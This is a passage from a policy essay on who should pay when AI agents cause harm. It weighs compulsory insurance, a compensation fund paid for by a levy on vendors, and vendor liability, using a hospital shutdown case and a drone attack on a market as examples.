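Compulsory insurance would help when the principal can't be found or whoever is liable can't pay. A vendor could require proof of cover before it let an agent use powerful tools, and the policy would be attached to the account. Once the vendor had traced the shutdown to the contractor's account, the hospital patients could claim on his policy without finding the client.

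An insurer that paid for every harm traced to an account, up to the full $2 million, could charge careful operators less. In the example above, the premium could fall by as much as $160,000, which is more than the precautions cost. This would work only if the insurer could check that operators took the precautions and if harms could usually be traced to the account. The law would also have to override the usual exclusion for deliberate wrongdoing.

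Some harms will never be traced to any account. In Britain, motor insurers jointly fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hurt by drivers nobody can trace. A levy on vendors could fund a similar scheme for AI agents. It would compensate victims, but an untraced principal would still have no reason to be careful.

The other possibility is to make the vendor pay. Vendors are easier to find than their customers and usually richer, and they decide who gets an account. If vendors had to pay whenever a customer could not be found or could not pay, they would have good reason to check identities, demand insurance and limit what anonymous users can do. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, takes a similar approach. Lopez reports that it would make the companies behind AI agents liable when the agents hack into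 other people's systems.

Vendors can reasonably object that they don't see what an agent does in the outside world, and that honest customers would pay higher prices. Some of the most dangerous users would also switch to models they can run themselves, leaving no log to search. These are reasons to limit vendors' liability, for example by capping it or confining it to agents with especially powerful tools. They are weaker reasons to leave the whole loss with the patients, who were even less able to prevent it.

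Vendor liability could also undermine tracing. Chocron and colleagues' method relies on the vendor to search its logs honestly, but a vendor that has to pay for every match would prefer not to find any. The law could reverse that incentive by presuming a vendor liable if it cannot produce proper logs and releasing it if it identifies a customer who can pay. The vendor would then want to find the right account and to avoid customers with no money or insurance.

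Under that rule, a vendor in the hospital case would have to compensate the patients itself, even if it named a contractor who could not pay. Some courts similarly make the remaining defendants cover a missing party's share. The vendor would then have a financial reason to look for the client, and more money to spend on the search than the patients have.

The families in the market case would gain much less. If the drones' software ran on board, there was no hosted model, and therefore no vendor log or account to trace. Investigators would have to look for the liaison through the militia's messages and payments, or through whoever supplied the drones.
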